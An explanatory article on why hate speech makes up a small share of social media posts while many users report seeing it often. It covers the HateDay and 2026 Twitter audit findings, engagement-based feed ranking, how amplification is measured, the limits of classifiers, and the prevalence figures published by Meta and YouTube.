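# Why hate speech is a small share of social media posts yet many users report seeing it often, and what recommendation algorithms contribute

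## What counts as hate speech, how exposure is counted, and how a feed is ranked

Hate speech is an attack, abuse or threat against a person or group because of a characteristic such as religion, race or gender. Most large social media platforms prohibit it, and it makes up a small share of posts. For *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), trained annotators labelled a random sample of tweets from a single day on Twitter (now X) and found that 0.7% were hateful on average. Yet in a 2023 survey by UNESCO and the polling firm Ipsos, about two thirds of users said they often encounter hate speech.

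HateDay compares the two figures and suggests that the contrast points to the "potential role of recommendation algorithms in amplifying harmful content". People generally read a feed that software has put together for them, rather than a random sample of posts. If the software favours posts that provoke a reaction, hateful posts may make up a larger share of the feed than of all posts on the platform.

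The two figures can't show whether that is right. One is a share of posts and the other a share of people, so they would differ even on a platform with no ranking. The annotators worked from a written definition, while survey respondents mostly go by their own sense of the term. Users also choose whom to follow, so their feeds would differ from a random sample of posts even without ranking.

### Hateful, offensive, toxic and divisive posts

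Definitions of hate speech disagree mostly about which characteristics count. The HateDay annotators included political affiliation, so they labelled the German tweet "Greens are vermin" as hateful. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) studied tweets from the same day using a narrower definition from Twitter's own policy, which covered race, religion, gender and similar characteristics but not politics. They found that an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful, which is lower than the HateDay average. The two averages cover different sets of samples, so the definition need not explain the whole difference, but leaving out political groups must account for a good part of it, because they were among the most common targets in HateDay.

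Offensive content means insults, threats or profanity that don't target a protected characteristic, such as HateDay's example, "Stop spewing rubbish, fool." It ranges from 2.5 times as common as hate speech in French to 19 times as common in Portuguese.

Toxic content is anything that a human rater or a classifier (a program that labels or scores posts) scores as rude or hostile. "What a stupid question" would probably qualify. The category includes nearly all offensive posts and most hate speech. Because offensive posts are much more common than hate speech, a feed that has become more toxic probably contains more ordinary rudeness, and may or may not contain more hate speech. Classifiers built to detect hate speech also give high scores to some posts that are only offensive. Tonneau and colleagues examined the 0.5% of tweets that the best available classifiers scored as most hateful and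 found that, on average, 38% were offensive but not hateful.

Divisive content expresses anger or animosity towards a political or social out-group (a group the author does not belong to). It can be polite. For example, "That party has never cared about working people" contains no insult or swear word, and annotators using HateDay's three labels (hateful, offensive, neutral) would most likely label it neutral.

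The table sorts five posts under these headings. The first three are HateDay's examples and the last two are invented.

| Post | Hate speech | Offensive | Toxic | Divisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Venezuelans are useless" | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "Stop spewing rubbish, fool." | no | yes | yes | no |
| "Greens are vermin" | only if political groups count | if they do not | yes | yes |
| "That party has never cared about working people" | no | no | probably not | yes |
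| "People of that faith should not be teachers" | yes | no | perhaps not | yes |

The last row shows that some hate speech is not toxic. A call to shut a religious group out of a profession attacks that group however mildly it is worded, and a classifier trained to spot rudeness can miss it. The column for divisive content depends on how "divisive" is defined. In the broad sense, nearly all hate speech is divisive, but researchers often measure only animosity between political camps, which might not include an attack on Venezuelans.

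HateDay supports its inference by citing *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). That study measured divisive content by asking Twitter users whether the people who wrote the political tweets in their feeds were expressing animosity towards an out-group. The 2026 audit of the same day's tweets cites the same study for its claim that exposure to hate is "likely higher" in feeds optimised for engagement, meaning likes, replies, shares, viewing time and other measurable reactions. Both papers therefore use a finding about divisive posts as evidence about hate speech. This assumes that ranking affects the two in similar ways, which is a reasonable guess.

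### Posts, views and users

Suppose a platform has ten users who together publish 1,000 posts in a day. Three of the posts are hateful. Each user scrolls past 100 posts, which makes 1,000 views in all.

Post prevalence, the share of all posts that are hateful, is 0.3% and is fixed once the posts are published. View prevalence is the share of all views that go to hateful posts. Reach is the share of users who see at least one hateful post in a given period, here a day. Both depend on where the three posts appear in users' feeds.

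| What happens to the three hateful posts | Post prevalence | View prevalence | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees any of them | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| One user sees all three | 0.3% | 0.3% | 10% |
| Three users see one each | 0.3% | 0.3% | 30% |
| One goes viral: eight users see it, one of the eight also sees a second, and nobody sees the third | 0.3% | 0.9% | 80% |

In the last case, three posts in a thousand are hateful, and eight users in ten saw hate speech that day. Both figures are accurate. Seven of the eight saw only one hateful post among a hundred. The row doesn't show why the post went viral. A ranking algorithm might have promoted it, or a user with many followers might have reposted it.

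Reach also grows with the length of the period, because a user who has seen one hateful post stays in the count however long the period is. View prevalence doesn't tend to grow in this way. A reach figure therefore means very little unless its period is stated. A survey answer such as "often" is even harder to interpret, because it combines reach with frequency and depends on the user's memory of both.

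Attention on real platforms is very uneven, as in the viral row. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, reports that the top fifth of an account's videos on TikTok get 76% of its views, and that the top 1% of authors on Twitter received 80% of tweet views. A random sample gives each post the same weight, so it consists mostly of posts that few people saw, and it cannot show whether the hateful posts were among the few that many people saw.

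Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge in the HateDay paper that views matter more than post prevalence if the concern is harm, but they had no view counts for that day. As a substitute, they drew a second sample for the later audit in which a tweet's chance of selection rose with the likes, replies, retweets and quote tweets it had collected within ten minutes of posting. This gets closer to what people saw, but it is still a rough proxy, because posts that provoke people collect more replies per view than other posts, and hateful posts may well be provocative.

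### How a ranked feed works

Narayanan describes three ways a post can reach a user's feed: the user subscribes to its author, someone the user follows shares it, or an algorithm selects it regardless of who wrote it. Platforms mix all three. Twitter relied almost entirely on the first two until it introduced a ranked feed in 2016, and platforms have generally moved towards the third since then.

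X is a convenient example because it has published the code for its main feed, For You. Its engineers announced the release on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). The company's notes to the May update describe the steps in ranking posts.

A platform first gathers candidate posts, because scoring every post for every user would take too much computation. Narayanan puts the usual number of candidates at a few hundred. X gathers recent posts by accounts the user follows, along with posts by other accounts that a similarity search matches to the user's past behaviour (X, 2026). It then filters out duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts by authors the user has blocked.

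Next, a model estimates how likely the user is to react to each remaining post in different ways. X's list has fifteen reactions, including liking, replying, reposting and lingering over a post. Four of the fifteen are unfavourable: marking a post as not interesting, muting the author, blocking the author, and reporting. The estimates are based on records of past behaviour. Narayanan summarises the method, on any of the big platforms, as predicting a user's reaction from how similar users reacted to similar posts.

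The software then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of the reaction × predicted probability of the reaction)

Favourable reactions carry positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting carry negative ones. After some adjustments, such as lowering the scores of posts by an author who would otherwise appear repeatedly, the software sorts the posts by score, highest first. This method is called engagement-based ranking. Other platforms use a similar method but define engagement differently. YouTube's main target, for instance, is expected watch time.

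An invented example shows how the weights affect ranking. A like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −50. A holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and no chance of a report, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. An insulting post about a rival party has a 4% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply and a 0.2% chance of a report, so it scores 0.04 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.34 and ranks above the photo. If a reply counts 2 instead of 10, the photo scores 0.12 and the insulting post 0.02, so the photo ranks higher.

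The formula has no term for hostility, so a hostile post rises only if people tend to react to such posts and the company gives those reactions enough weight. Narayanan notes that platforms also increasingly demote posts in the ranking when a classifier estimates that they are hateful. The same algorithm could therefore promote divisive posts and demote hateful ones, which is another reason not to treat evidence about divisive posts as evidence about hateful ones.

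Researchers have to examine the feeds users receive, because the published code alone doesn't show how ranking affects them. Twitter published an earlier version in 2023, which multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by between two and four. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Narayanan warned against taking this as two to four times the reach. A higher score moves a post up some feeds, some of those users react, and their reactions alter later predictions, so the total effect depends on the post and the audience.

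### Amplification and the choice of comparison

Amplification is how much more of a particular kind of content a ranked feed shows than a stated comparison feed. As a ratio, it is the content's share of the ranked feed divided by its share of the comparison feed. A ratio of 1 means the shares are equal, and a ratio below 1 means the content makes up a smaller share of the ranked feed.

Ranked feeds are usually compared with a chronological feed, which shows recent posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. According to NDTV's *Elon Musk Launches 'Following' Feed On X*, X's AI system Grok now ranks posts in the tab for followed accounts by default, but users can still choose chronological order.

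The choice of comparison can greatly change the measured amplification. Suppose 0.3% of all posts on a platform are hateful, but 0.9% of the posts in one user's ranked feed are. Compared with a random sample of posts, amplification is 3. If the user follows some unpleasant accounts, a chronological feed might be 0.6% hateful, and compared with that feed, amplification is 1.5. Both calculations are correct, but the first attributes to the algorithm the whole difference between this user's feed and the average post, including the effect of which accounts the user chose to follow. The HateDay inference has the same weakness because it also starts from a random sample.

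Milli and colleagues give an example of how this can mislead. For some years, many people believed that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step to extreme political channels. Later studies found that viewers often arrived through subscriptions and links from other websites, which suggests that much of the demand already existed.

Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one also cannot show whether users want what the ranking promotes. A user who follows a newspaper columnist may like the angry columns and skip the rest, but cannot follow only the angry ones. If ranking then moves those columns to the top, the user may want them there on reflection or may only be reacting by reflex, and the ratio would be the same in both cases. To distinguish the two, Milli and colleagues also asked users whether they wanted to see more like each tweet, and built a third feed from the answers.

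Audits can also be biased in the other direction, understating amplification, and this bias is harder to remove. Earlier recommendations partly determine which accounts a user follows. One of the fifteen reactions X predicts is whether the user will follow the author, and one of the feed's sources is suggestions of whom to follow. Someone who found an angry account through the ranked feed last year and followed it now sees its posts in the chronological feed too. In the example above, if earlier recommendations had raised the hateful share of the chronological feed from 0.3% to 0.6%, an audit today would report amplification of 1.5, when the algorithm's influence over the whole period was closer to 3.

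A newest-first feed isn't neutral either. It favours whoever posts most often, and Narayanan points out in the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that it is also an algorithm, though a simple one, and tends to reward accounts that are already popular. People also adapt their posts to what gets attention. Narayanan cites research finding that American politicians became less civil on Twitter because uncivil posts got more attention. To the extent that ranking supplied the extra attention, it changed what people wrote. Comparing the ranked feed, the chronological feed and the random sample can't isolate this effect, because the resulting posts appear in all three.

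## Hand-labelled random samples of posts

To measure post prevalence, researchers need a full list of what people posted, a random sample from that list, and readers to judge each sampled post. The list is usually the hardest to get because platforms rarely give outsiders access to everything, but HateDay and the 2026 audit both use a record of all 375 million public tweets, including retweets, from the 24 hours up to the afternoon of 21 September 2022. Software collected each tweet about ten minutes after it went up, so Twitter and the author had little time to delete it first.

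For HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues drew 240,000 tweets from this record, an average of 20,000 for each of twelve groups. Eight groups are languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish), and four are countries where English was the main language on Twitter (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). Three annotators read each tweet. The released dataset contains a single label for each tweet (hateful, offensive or neutral) and the target of each hateful tweet.

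The share of tweets that were hateful varied widely around the 0.7% average, from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Sampling error is too small to explain this difference. A rate of 0.7% among 20,000 tweets means 140 hateful tweets, and chance would usually change that count by no more than about 23 in either direction.

### A larger sample under Twitter's own rules

For their 2026 audit, Tonneau and colleagues used the same record to check whether Twitter enforced its own rules, so their annotators applied the company's Hateful Conduct Policy as it stood that September. For each of the twelve groups, they read 30,000 tweets drawn at random and 15,000 drawn in proportion to early engagement, for a total of 540,000 tweets. Only the random samples can be used to estimate the share of posts that are hateful.

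Thirty-six annotators, all native or near-native speakers, labelled the tweets in groups of three. The researchers added four test items with known answers to every batch of 2,500 tweets, and an annotator who mislabelled one had to redo the whole batch.

| Group | Hateful tweets among 30,000 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.60% |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% |
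| German | 74 | 0.25% |
| English | 58 | 0.19% |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% |
| India | 167 | 0.56% |
| Kenya | 59 | 0.20% |
| United States | 52 | 0.17% |
| Nigeria | 51 | 0.17% |

Across the eight languages, 706 of the 240,000 tweets were hateful, which gives the average of 0.29%. (HateDay's sample was coincidentally the same size, but was spread over twelve groups rather than eight.) Sixty of the 706 were violent, meaning that they threatened people directly or called for physical harm or extermination. That is 0.025% of all tweets, or one in 4,000. An earlier version of the paper put the average for hate speech at 0.42%.

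Tonneau and colleagues multiplied each language's rate by its number of original tweets and added up the results, which gave about 225,000 hateful tweets for the day, with a margin of error from roughly 202,000 to 250,000, and about 11,000 violent ones. The hateful tweets made up only 0.23% of the original tweets in the eight languages. This is lower than the simple average of the eight rates, 0.29%, because English had a fairly low rate and supplied about half of those tweets, while the simple average gives equal weight to German, which accounts for under 1% of Twitter's original tweets. The rate in French is not close to either average, and the estimate of what a single user would come across, about one hateful tweet every two days, also varies by language.

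### Why one day has two rates

The main known difference is that HateDay counted attacks on political groups and the audit did not. This matters most in German, where political hate made up 66% of the hate speech in HateDay, the highest share in any group of posts. In the audit, the most common targets were racial, ethnic and national groups, followed by gender.

The average is almost the same whichever groups are included. In the table, it is 0.27% for the four countries, 0.29% for the languages alone and 0.29% for all twelve groups.

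Politics could account for the whole drop from 0.7% to 0.29% only if nearly 60% of the hateful tweets in HateDay had political targets. German tweets exceeded that share, but they were the extreme case, so most of the other groups would have to come close to it. India might, since its rate fell by about two thirds between the two studies, from 1.7% to 0.56%, while Kenya's stayed at 0.2%. Because the rate fell so much in one country and not at all in the other, the cause looks more like a change in which targets count than a general tightening of standards. Still, some of the difference between the studies probably comes from how each team settled borderline tweets.

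The broader definition is arguably better for comparison with surveys. People who see their party's supporters described as vermin are likely to call it hate even if the platform's policy doesn't protect political affiliation.

### Why a classifier can't do the counting

Hiring people to read half a million tweets is slow and expensive, while a classifier could score all 375 million. But hate speech is so rare that a classifier with even a small error rate on ordinary posts would wrongly flag more of them than there are hateful posts.

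A hypothetical classifier with generous accuracy figures catches 90% of hateful posts (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the others (its false-positive rate). Among 100,000 tweets at the audit's prevalence, 290 are hateful, and the classifier catches 261 of them. It also flags 997 of the 99,710 harmless tweets. About one in five of its 1,258 flags is correct, so counting every flag as a hateful tweet would give a prevalence of 1.26%, more than four times the true rate.

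| True share of hateful posts | Right flags per 100,000 | Wrong flags per 100,000 | Flags that are right | Prevalence the flags suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29% | 261 | 997 | 21% | 1.26% |
| 0.7% | 630 | 993 | 39% | 1.62% |
| 30% | 27,000 | 700 | 97% | 27.7% |

The last row shows why people could think such a classifier works well. Researchers often build test sets by searching for posts that are likely to be hateful, because a random sample contains so few. In a test set that is 30% hateful, the same classifier looks excellent. HateDay tested real models on academic datasets and on a random sample, and found that the academic scores greatly overstate how well the models do on the random sample, especially in non-European languages.

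In principle there is a correction:

true prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

With the numbers above, (1.258% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) gives back 0.29%. But the correction needs a very precise false-positive rate. Suppose the researcher believes the rate is 1% when it is really 1.1%. The classifier flags 1.36% of tweets, and the formula returns 0.40%, which is too high by more than a third. If the real rate is instead 0.7%, the formula returns a negative prevalence. To measure the rate precisely enough, the researcher would have to hand-label a large random sample, which the classifier was supposed to make unnecessary.

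Real classifiers do worse than the invented one. Tonneau and colleagues tested widely used public models on their random samples and scored each by average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, averaged over strict and loose cut-offs. A perfect model would score 1, but the best model scored 0.31 in French, 0.11 in English and 0.02 in Turkish. In eleven of the twelve groups, the best was Perspective, a commercial tool for scoring toxicity. The researchers also tested GPT-5.1, a large language model from OpenAI, which caught most of the hate speech only by also flagging a great many harmless tweets. Newer models may do better.

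Classifiers wrongly flag merely offensive tweets, and also many that quote or mention hateful language without endorsing it. This second problem is severe for word lists. Tonneau and colleagues searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases that explicitly call for killing a racial or religious group. They read the 90 matches and judged five to be violent hate speech. Since 94% of the matches were wrong even for phrases this extreme, a count of milder slurs needs very careful checking.

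### How far the annotators agreed

The same arithmetic applies to human annotators. If they mislabelled 0.1% of harmless tweets as hateful, the measured prevalence would rise from 0.29% to about 0.39%. Using three annotators protects strongly against this if they make mistakes independently. If each wrongly marked 1% of harmless tweets as hateful, two or more would mislabel the same tweet in only about 0.03% of cases.

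Their mistakes are not fully independent, though, because the same ambiguous joke can mislead all of them. Agreement among the audit's annotators across the three labels was 0.50 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was highest for Turkish, at 0.65, and lowest for Spanish, at 0.36.

Annotators discussed tweets on which they had no majority, and the first author then reviewed every tweet that even one annotator had called hateful. Tonneau and colleagues examined 423 tweets whose final label was hateful. Only one of the three annotators had originally chosen that label for 169 of them (40%), while all three had chosen it for 103 (24%). Requiring all three to agree would have produced a much lower prevalence.

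The study also undercounts hateful tweets, because any that all three annotators missed never reached the review. Coded political language and in-group slang seem most likely to be missed this way. The broad result holds despite these errors, since even double the 0.29% estimate would be fewer than one tweet in 150. But small differences between languages or between studies deserve little trust.

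### What Twitter removed

The audit gives good reason to doubt that removal by moderators explains why hate speech is rare on the platform. When Tonneau and colleagues checked in February 2023, five months after the sampled day, 562 of the 706 hateful tweets (80%) were still online.

Twitter may not have removed all of the missing 20%. It had suspended the accounts that posted 8.6% of the hateful tweets, which took all of those accounts' tweets offline. Another 11.8% had disappeared individually, and it is unclear from the data whether Twitter or the users deleted them. Twitter therefore removed between about 9% and 20% of the hateful tweets.

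Neutral tweets disappear too, as people delete their own tweets and Twitter suspends spammers. After adjustment for language and for features of the tweet and account, hateful tweets were about as likely to disappear as neutral ones. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. Across the four country samples, hateful tweets were 5.5 points more likely to disappear than neutral ones, but almost all of that difference came from India.

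Twelve of the 60 violent tweets had disappeared, as had 132 of the 646 others, or about 20% of each group. With only 60 violent tweets, the comparison could reliably detect only a gap of about 15 percentage points or more, so Twitter may have given violent posts some modest priority. Hateful tweets with the most early engagement were no more likely to disappear than the rest. Removal rates were also similar, between 20% and 23%, regardless of how many annotators had called a tweet hateful.

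Twitter's policy also allowed it to leave a tweet up but show it to fewer people. The researchers found no sign that Twitter did this to violent tweets, which drew no less early engagement than comparable tweets, though the numbers are again small.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, between the sampled day and the check. His management reinstated some suspended accounts, which could have brought hateful tweets back online. The researchers found 31 reinstated accounts in their data, but none of the sampled tweets from those accounts was hateful, so the reinstatements seem not to have affected the result.

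The 0.29% rate therefore describes tweets ten minutes after posting, before most moderation could have happened, and later removals hardly changed the mix. Twitter may have deleted some posts within those ten minutes, and its rules may have deterred others. But the explicit calls for killing found in the phrase search were all still up after ten minutes, even though no content is easier to catch automatically.

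The same study also simulated a system in which moderators first review the tweets that combine a high classifier score with high early engagement. With the staff Twitter reported in 2023, this would prevent about a quarter of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over the six languages with staffing figures. Preventing 80% in all eight languages would cost an estimated 7.9% of the company's 2021 revenue, or 1.3% for English alone.

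### Earlier estimates, and X after the sale

For *Mechachal* (2016), Gagliardone and colleagues had people label Facebook statements about Ethiopian politics, a setting with a reputation for ethnic incitement, and classed under 1% as hate speech. Alexandra Siegel's review chapter *Online Hate Speech* (2020) concluded that hate speech makes up a small fraction of posts on mainstream platforms.

Other early work is harder to compare. Mondal, Silva and Benevenuto (2017), in *A Measurement Study of Hate Speech in Social Media*, searched Twitter and the anonymous app Whisper for sentences with a structure like "I hate" followed by a group. This method finds unmistakable examples but misses nearly all hate speech phrased another way, so it is more useful for studying who is targeted than for estimating prevalence.

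Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) reported a much higher figure in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*. They estimated that 6.25% of unmoderated comments in the most popular Reddit communities broke widely shared norms in 2016, and 4.28% in 2020–21. These violations include much more than hate speech. Personal attacks were the most common, and bigotry and vulgarity also counted. The estimate is therefore closer to a measure of toxic content, which we would expect to be roughly several times as common as hate speech, based on HateDay's counts of offensive tweets.

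Both samples from September 2022 were taken five weeks before Musk bought the company. The best-known study of the following months is *X Under Musk's Leadership* (2025), in which Hickey, Fessler and colleagues followed English-language posts from the start of 2022 to June 2023. They counted posts that contained terms from a list of hateful words and that a classifier scored as toxic. The weekly rate of such posts was about 50% higher after the purchase than in the months before it, and it remained elevated until at least May 2023. The rise began shortly before the sale, and the researchers did not attribute it to any particular policy.

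Their method has the weaknesses of word lists and classifiers, so it measures the level of hate speech poorly. It measures change better, because errors that stay constant from week to week largely cancel out in comparisons between weeks. As a rough illustration, a 50% rise would take the audit's figure from 0.29% to 0.44%, still below one post in 200. X may have changed substantially since mid-2023, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for the platform today.

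### What the samples leave out

The annotators saw only text, so a hateful picture posted with an innocuous caption counts as neutral. This probably biases the rates downwards, and the results can't be applied to video platforms such as TikTok. A single day is also weak evidence for a general rate. Hate speech may surge after an attack or during an election, and users' reports may reflect those periods rather than a typical day.

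The eight languages together cover a little over half of that day's original tweets. The eight exclude Japanese, which accounted for 21%, more than any language except English. For the country samples, the researchers had to infer location from what users wrote in their profiles, which worked for only about a quarter of users.

Checking the labels independently is difficult. Twitter's terms of service allowed Tonneau and colleagues to publish the tweets' ID numbers but not their text. Anyone who wants to reread the tweets has to fetch them from the platform, and cannot retrieve any that Twitter or the people who posted them have deleted.

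The samples exclude retweets, so a hateful tweet that a thousand people retweet counts only once. They also include many tweets that hardly anyone reads. In the audit's random language samples, 57% of tweets are replies, many of which a user would see only by opening the conversation under another tweet.

Tonneau and colleagues found that two thirds of the hateful tweets had drawn no reaction in the ten minutes before collection. The top 11% of hateful tweets received 80% of their reactions, and the top 1%, about seven tweets out of 706, received roughly half. These shares are imprecise because they rest on ten minutes of reactions and, for the top 1%, only about seven tweets. But if views were anywhere near as concentrated as these reactions, how much hate speech people saw that day depended mainly on which feeds a handful of tweets reached.

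## What platforms report about views of hateful content

Platforms have view counts that outside researchers lack, and a few use them to estimate view prevalence. Facebook (2019) described sampling content that people saw, having reviewers label each item, and publishing the share that breaks its rules. A post's chance of entering the sample is proportional to its views, so a post that nobody sees can't enter it.

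This comes much closer to measuring exposure than a count of posts does. It also includes the effect of ranking, because people saw much of the sampled content in ranked feeds. Scaling up a platform's published rate to allow for the algorithm would therefore be a mistake. But the rate can't show whether ranking raised or lowered it, because there is no other feed to compare it with.

### Sampling something this rare

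Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, now estimates that hate speech makes up about 0.02% of views. At that rate, a random sample of 100,000 views would include about 20 hateful ones, and chance alone could put the estimate between 0.011% and 0.029%. Reviewers would have to label roughly 300,000 views to reliably distinguish 0.02% from 0.01% or 0.03%.

Pinterest, the image-sharing site, reduces the work by sampling unevenly, as its engineers explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026). A model picks out content that looks risky or that many people are seeing, and the system samples it more heavily. To undo the bias this creates, each sampled view that breaks the rules counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

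prevalence = (1 / all views) × Σ (1 / chance of selection), summed over the sampled views that break the rules

Suppose a site has 10 million views in a day and a model marks 100,000 of them as risky. The site samples one in 10 of the risky views and one in 990 of the rest, which gives reviewers 20,000 views to label. They find 150 hateful views in the risky group, which represent 1,500, and one in the other group, which represents 990. The estimate is therefore 2,490 hateful views out of 10 million, or about 0.025%, and about 40% of it comes from the single view found in the other group. A poor model doesn't bias the estimate but makes it noisier, because more of the hateful views fall in the thinly sampled group.

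At Pinterest a large language model applies the labels, and staff check it against items whose correct labels they know.

### Meta's figures since 2020

*Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (Kantor, 2020) gave Facebook's first estimate for hate speech. The company defined hate speech as a direct attack on people based on characteristics such as race, religion, gender or serious disease, but not political affiliation.

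| Period | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2020 | 0.10–0.11% | none published |
| April–June 2021 | 0.05% | none published |
| July–September 2021 | 0.03% | 0.02% |

The Facebook rate fell by about 70% in a year. According to Deccan Herald's *Hate speech content decreasing on Facebook, Instagram*, Meta attributed the fall to better technology and to ranking changes that reduced "problematic content" in the feed. If that is right, the ranking changes reduced exposure to hate speech in that period, contrary to what the HateDay inference would suggest. However, Meta was comparing its new ranking with its old one, so the new feed could still show more hate speech than a chronological feed would.

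The rate has changed little since. According to Michael West Media's *How online hate speech slips through the cracks at Meta*, Benjamin Good, Meta's global director of core policy, told an Australian royal commission on antisemitism in July 2026 that roughly 0.02% of content was hateful. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) lists only nudity and graphic violence as categories where prevalence changed noticeably in the first half of the year.

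Meta's prevalence figures for 2026 may not be strictly comparable with earlier ones. Meta moved from quarterly to half-yearly reports that year, though it still breaks the data down by quarter. It also announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools in measuring prevalence.

A group of outside advisers judged the metric reasonable, according to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019). The accounting firm EY later examined the figures for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded that Meta had stated them fairly "in all material respects", according to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022). But EY judged the figures against criteria that Meta had specified, and did not assess whether the rules capture what users would call hate.

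### YouTube and X

When Facebook published its first estimate, neither Twitter nor YouTube disclosed a comparable figure, according to The Jakarta Post's *Facebook offers up first ever estimate of hate speech prevalence* (2020). In April 2021, YouTube introduced its violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos breaking any of its Community Guidelines. The first figure, for the last quarter of 2020, was 0.16–0.18%, which YouTube said was down more than 70% from three years earlier. The rate combines hate speech with nudity, violence and other violations, so it is only an upper limit on the share of views that go to videos breaking the hate speech rules.

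Before its sale, Twitter said in its transparency reports that rule-breaking tweets received less than 0.1% of all views. That figure counted only tweets the company had made users remove, so a platform that removed nothing would report zero. Most of the hateful tweets in the 2022 audit stayed up and would not have been counted.

Under Elon Musk, Twitter (now X) made several claims about views of hateful content but did not publish regular figures. In November 2022 Musk wrote that views of hate speech were a third lower than before a spike the previous month. In March 2023 the company publicised an analysis by the software firm Sprinklr, which started from a list of 300 slurs and found that hateful tweets got 67% fewer views each than tweets using the same words harmlessly. The analysis did not measure what share of all views went to hateful tweets. Linda Yaccarino, then chief executive,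 told the broadcaster CNBC in August 2023 that 99.9% of views were "healthy", but that term is too vague for the claim to be tested.

Hickey, Fessler and colleagues found that X had more hateful posts after the purchase and that likes on such posts had doubled. Likes aren't views, but it is hard to see how they could double while views fell by a third. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) reports that only Facebook, YouTube and Snap published prevalence figures at the time, and that Facebook's exact method is unclear.

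TikTok instead gave the Australian commission a count of removals. It took down more than 270,000 videos in 2025 for breaching its safety and civility rules, out of 336 million posted, according to Information Age's *Meta, TikTok grilled at antisemitism royal commission*. That is 0.08% of posts, but the count doesn't measure how many people watched the videos before they were removed, or how many similar videos TikTok missed.

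### What a single worldwide rate leaves out

A prevalence figure depends on written rules about what a platform prohibits. Meta (2026) told a British parliamentary committee that it could not give a prevalence figure for misinformation because it has no complete list of what is prohibited. Its policies do, however, specify what counts as hateful conduct, its current name for hate speech. Posts that those policies allow do not count as hateful in Meta's figure. These include most merely offensive posts, nearly all polite but divisive ones, and any hostility towards a group that Meta has chosen not to protect.

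Labelling errors matter even more here than in the Twitter samples because the rate is so low. If reviewers wrongly marked one harmless view in 10,000 as hateful, a true rate of 0.02% would come out as 0.03%. Missed violations would lower the figure. For nudity on Instagram, another category Meta tracks, the measured rate rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. A year earlier, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gave a similar explanation for an increase in graphic violence on Facebook. The hate speech figure could shift for the same reason, and hate is harder to label than nudity, particularly in languages where the company has fewer skilled reviewers.

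Kantor wrote that reviewers label samples across different languages and regions, but the headline figure is global. A country that supplies 1% of Facebook's views could have ten times the average prevalence and raise the worldwide figure by only about 0.002 percentage points. Prevalence probably does vary by language and region, since hateful tweets were more than five times as common in French as in Portuguese in the Twitter samples.

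The same problem arises with the groups that hate speech targets. *Platforms can't measure antisemitism*, in The Australian Jewish News, reports that Good told the commission Meta does not track hateful conduct by target, and that no major platform could tell from its own data whether antisemitism was rising or falling. If attacks on one group made up a twentieth of hateful views, members of that group would notice a fivefold increase, but hateful content's share of all views would rise only from 0.020% to 0.024%, which still rounds to 0.02%.

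The rate also doesn't show how hateful views are spread across users. The Online Hate Prevention Institute, an Australian charity, objects in *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* that a tiny percentage makes a vast quantity look trivial, and converts the rate into 577,430 hateful views a year per 100,000 Australian Facebook users. (Its worldwide total of 5.8 billion is too low on its own assumptions, since the same rate across three billion users gives about 17 billion.) The Australian figure averages just under six views per user a year, but the average would be the same whether every user saw about six or one in a hundred saw nearly 600 and the rest saw none.

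### The leaked estimates of what Facebook removed

In October 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. In one, from March 2021, staff estimated that the company's automated systems removed posts responsible for only 3–5% of views of hate speech. In 2019 an engineer had estimated 2%. Facebook had been telling the public that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems found more than 97% before any user reported it.

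A company can find most of the hate speech it removes before users report it and still leave most hate speech up. Suppose users publish 10,000 hateful posts and the company removes 400, of which its software found 388 and users reported 12. The company can then say that it found 97% of the hate speech it removed before anyone reported it, although 96% of the hateful posts are still up. Facebook's published figure was the share of removed posts that it found before users reported them, but many people took it as the share of all hate speech that Facebook caught.

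Facebook (2021) replied the same day in a post titled *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. The company accepted that the 97% figure doesn't show what it misses, but argued that removal is the wrong measure because it also reduces the distribution of posts that it leaves up. It said its most important metric was prevalence, which was then 0.05% of views. A spokesman also told the Journal that the leaked estimates covered only removal by automated systems.

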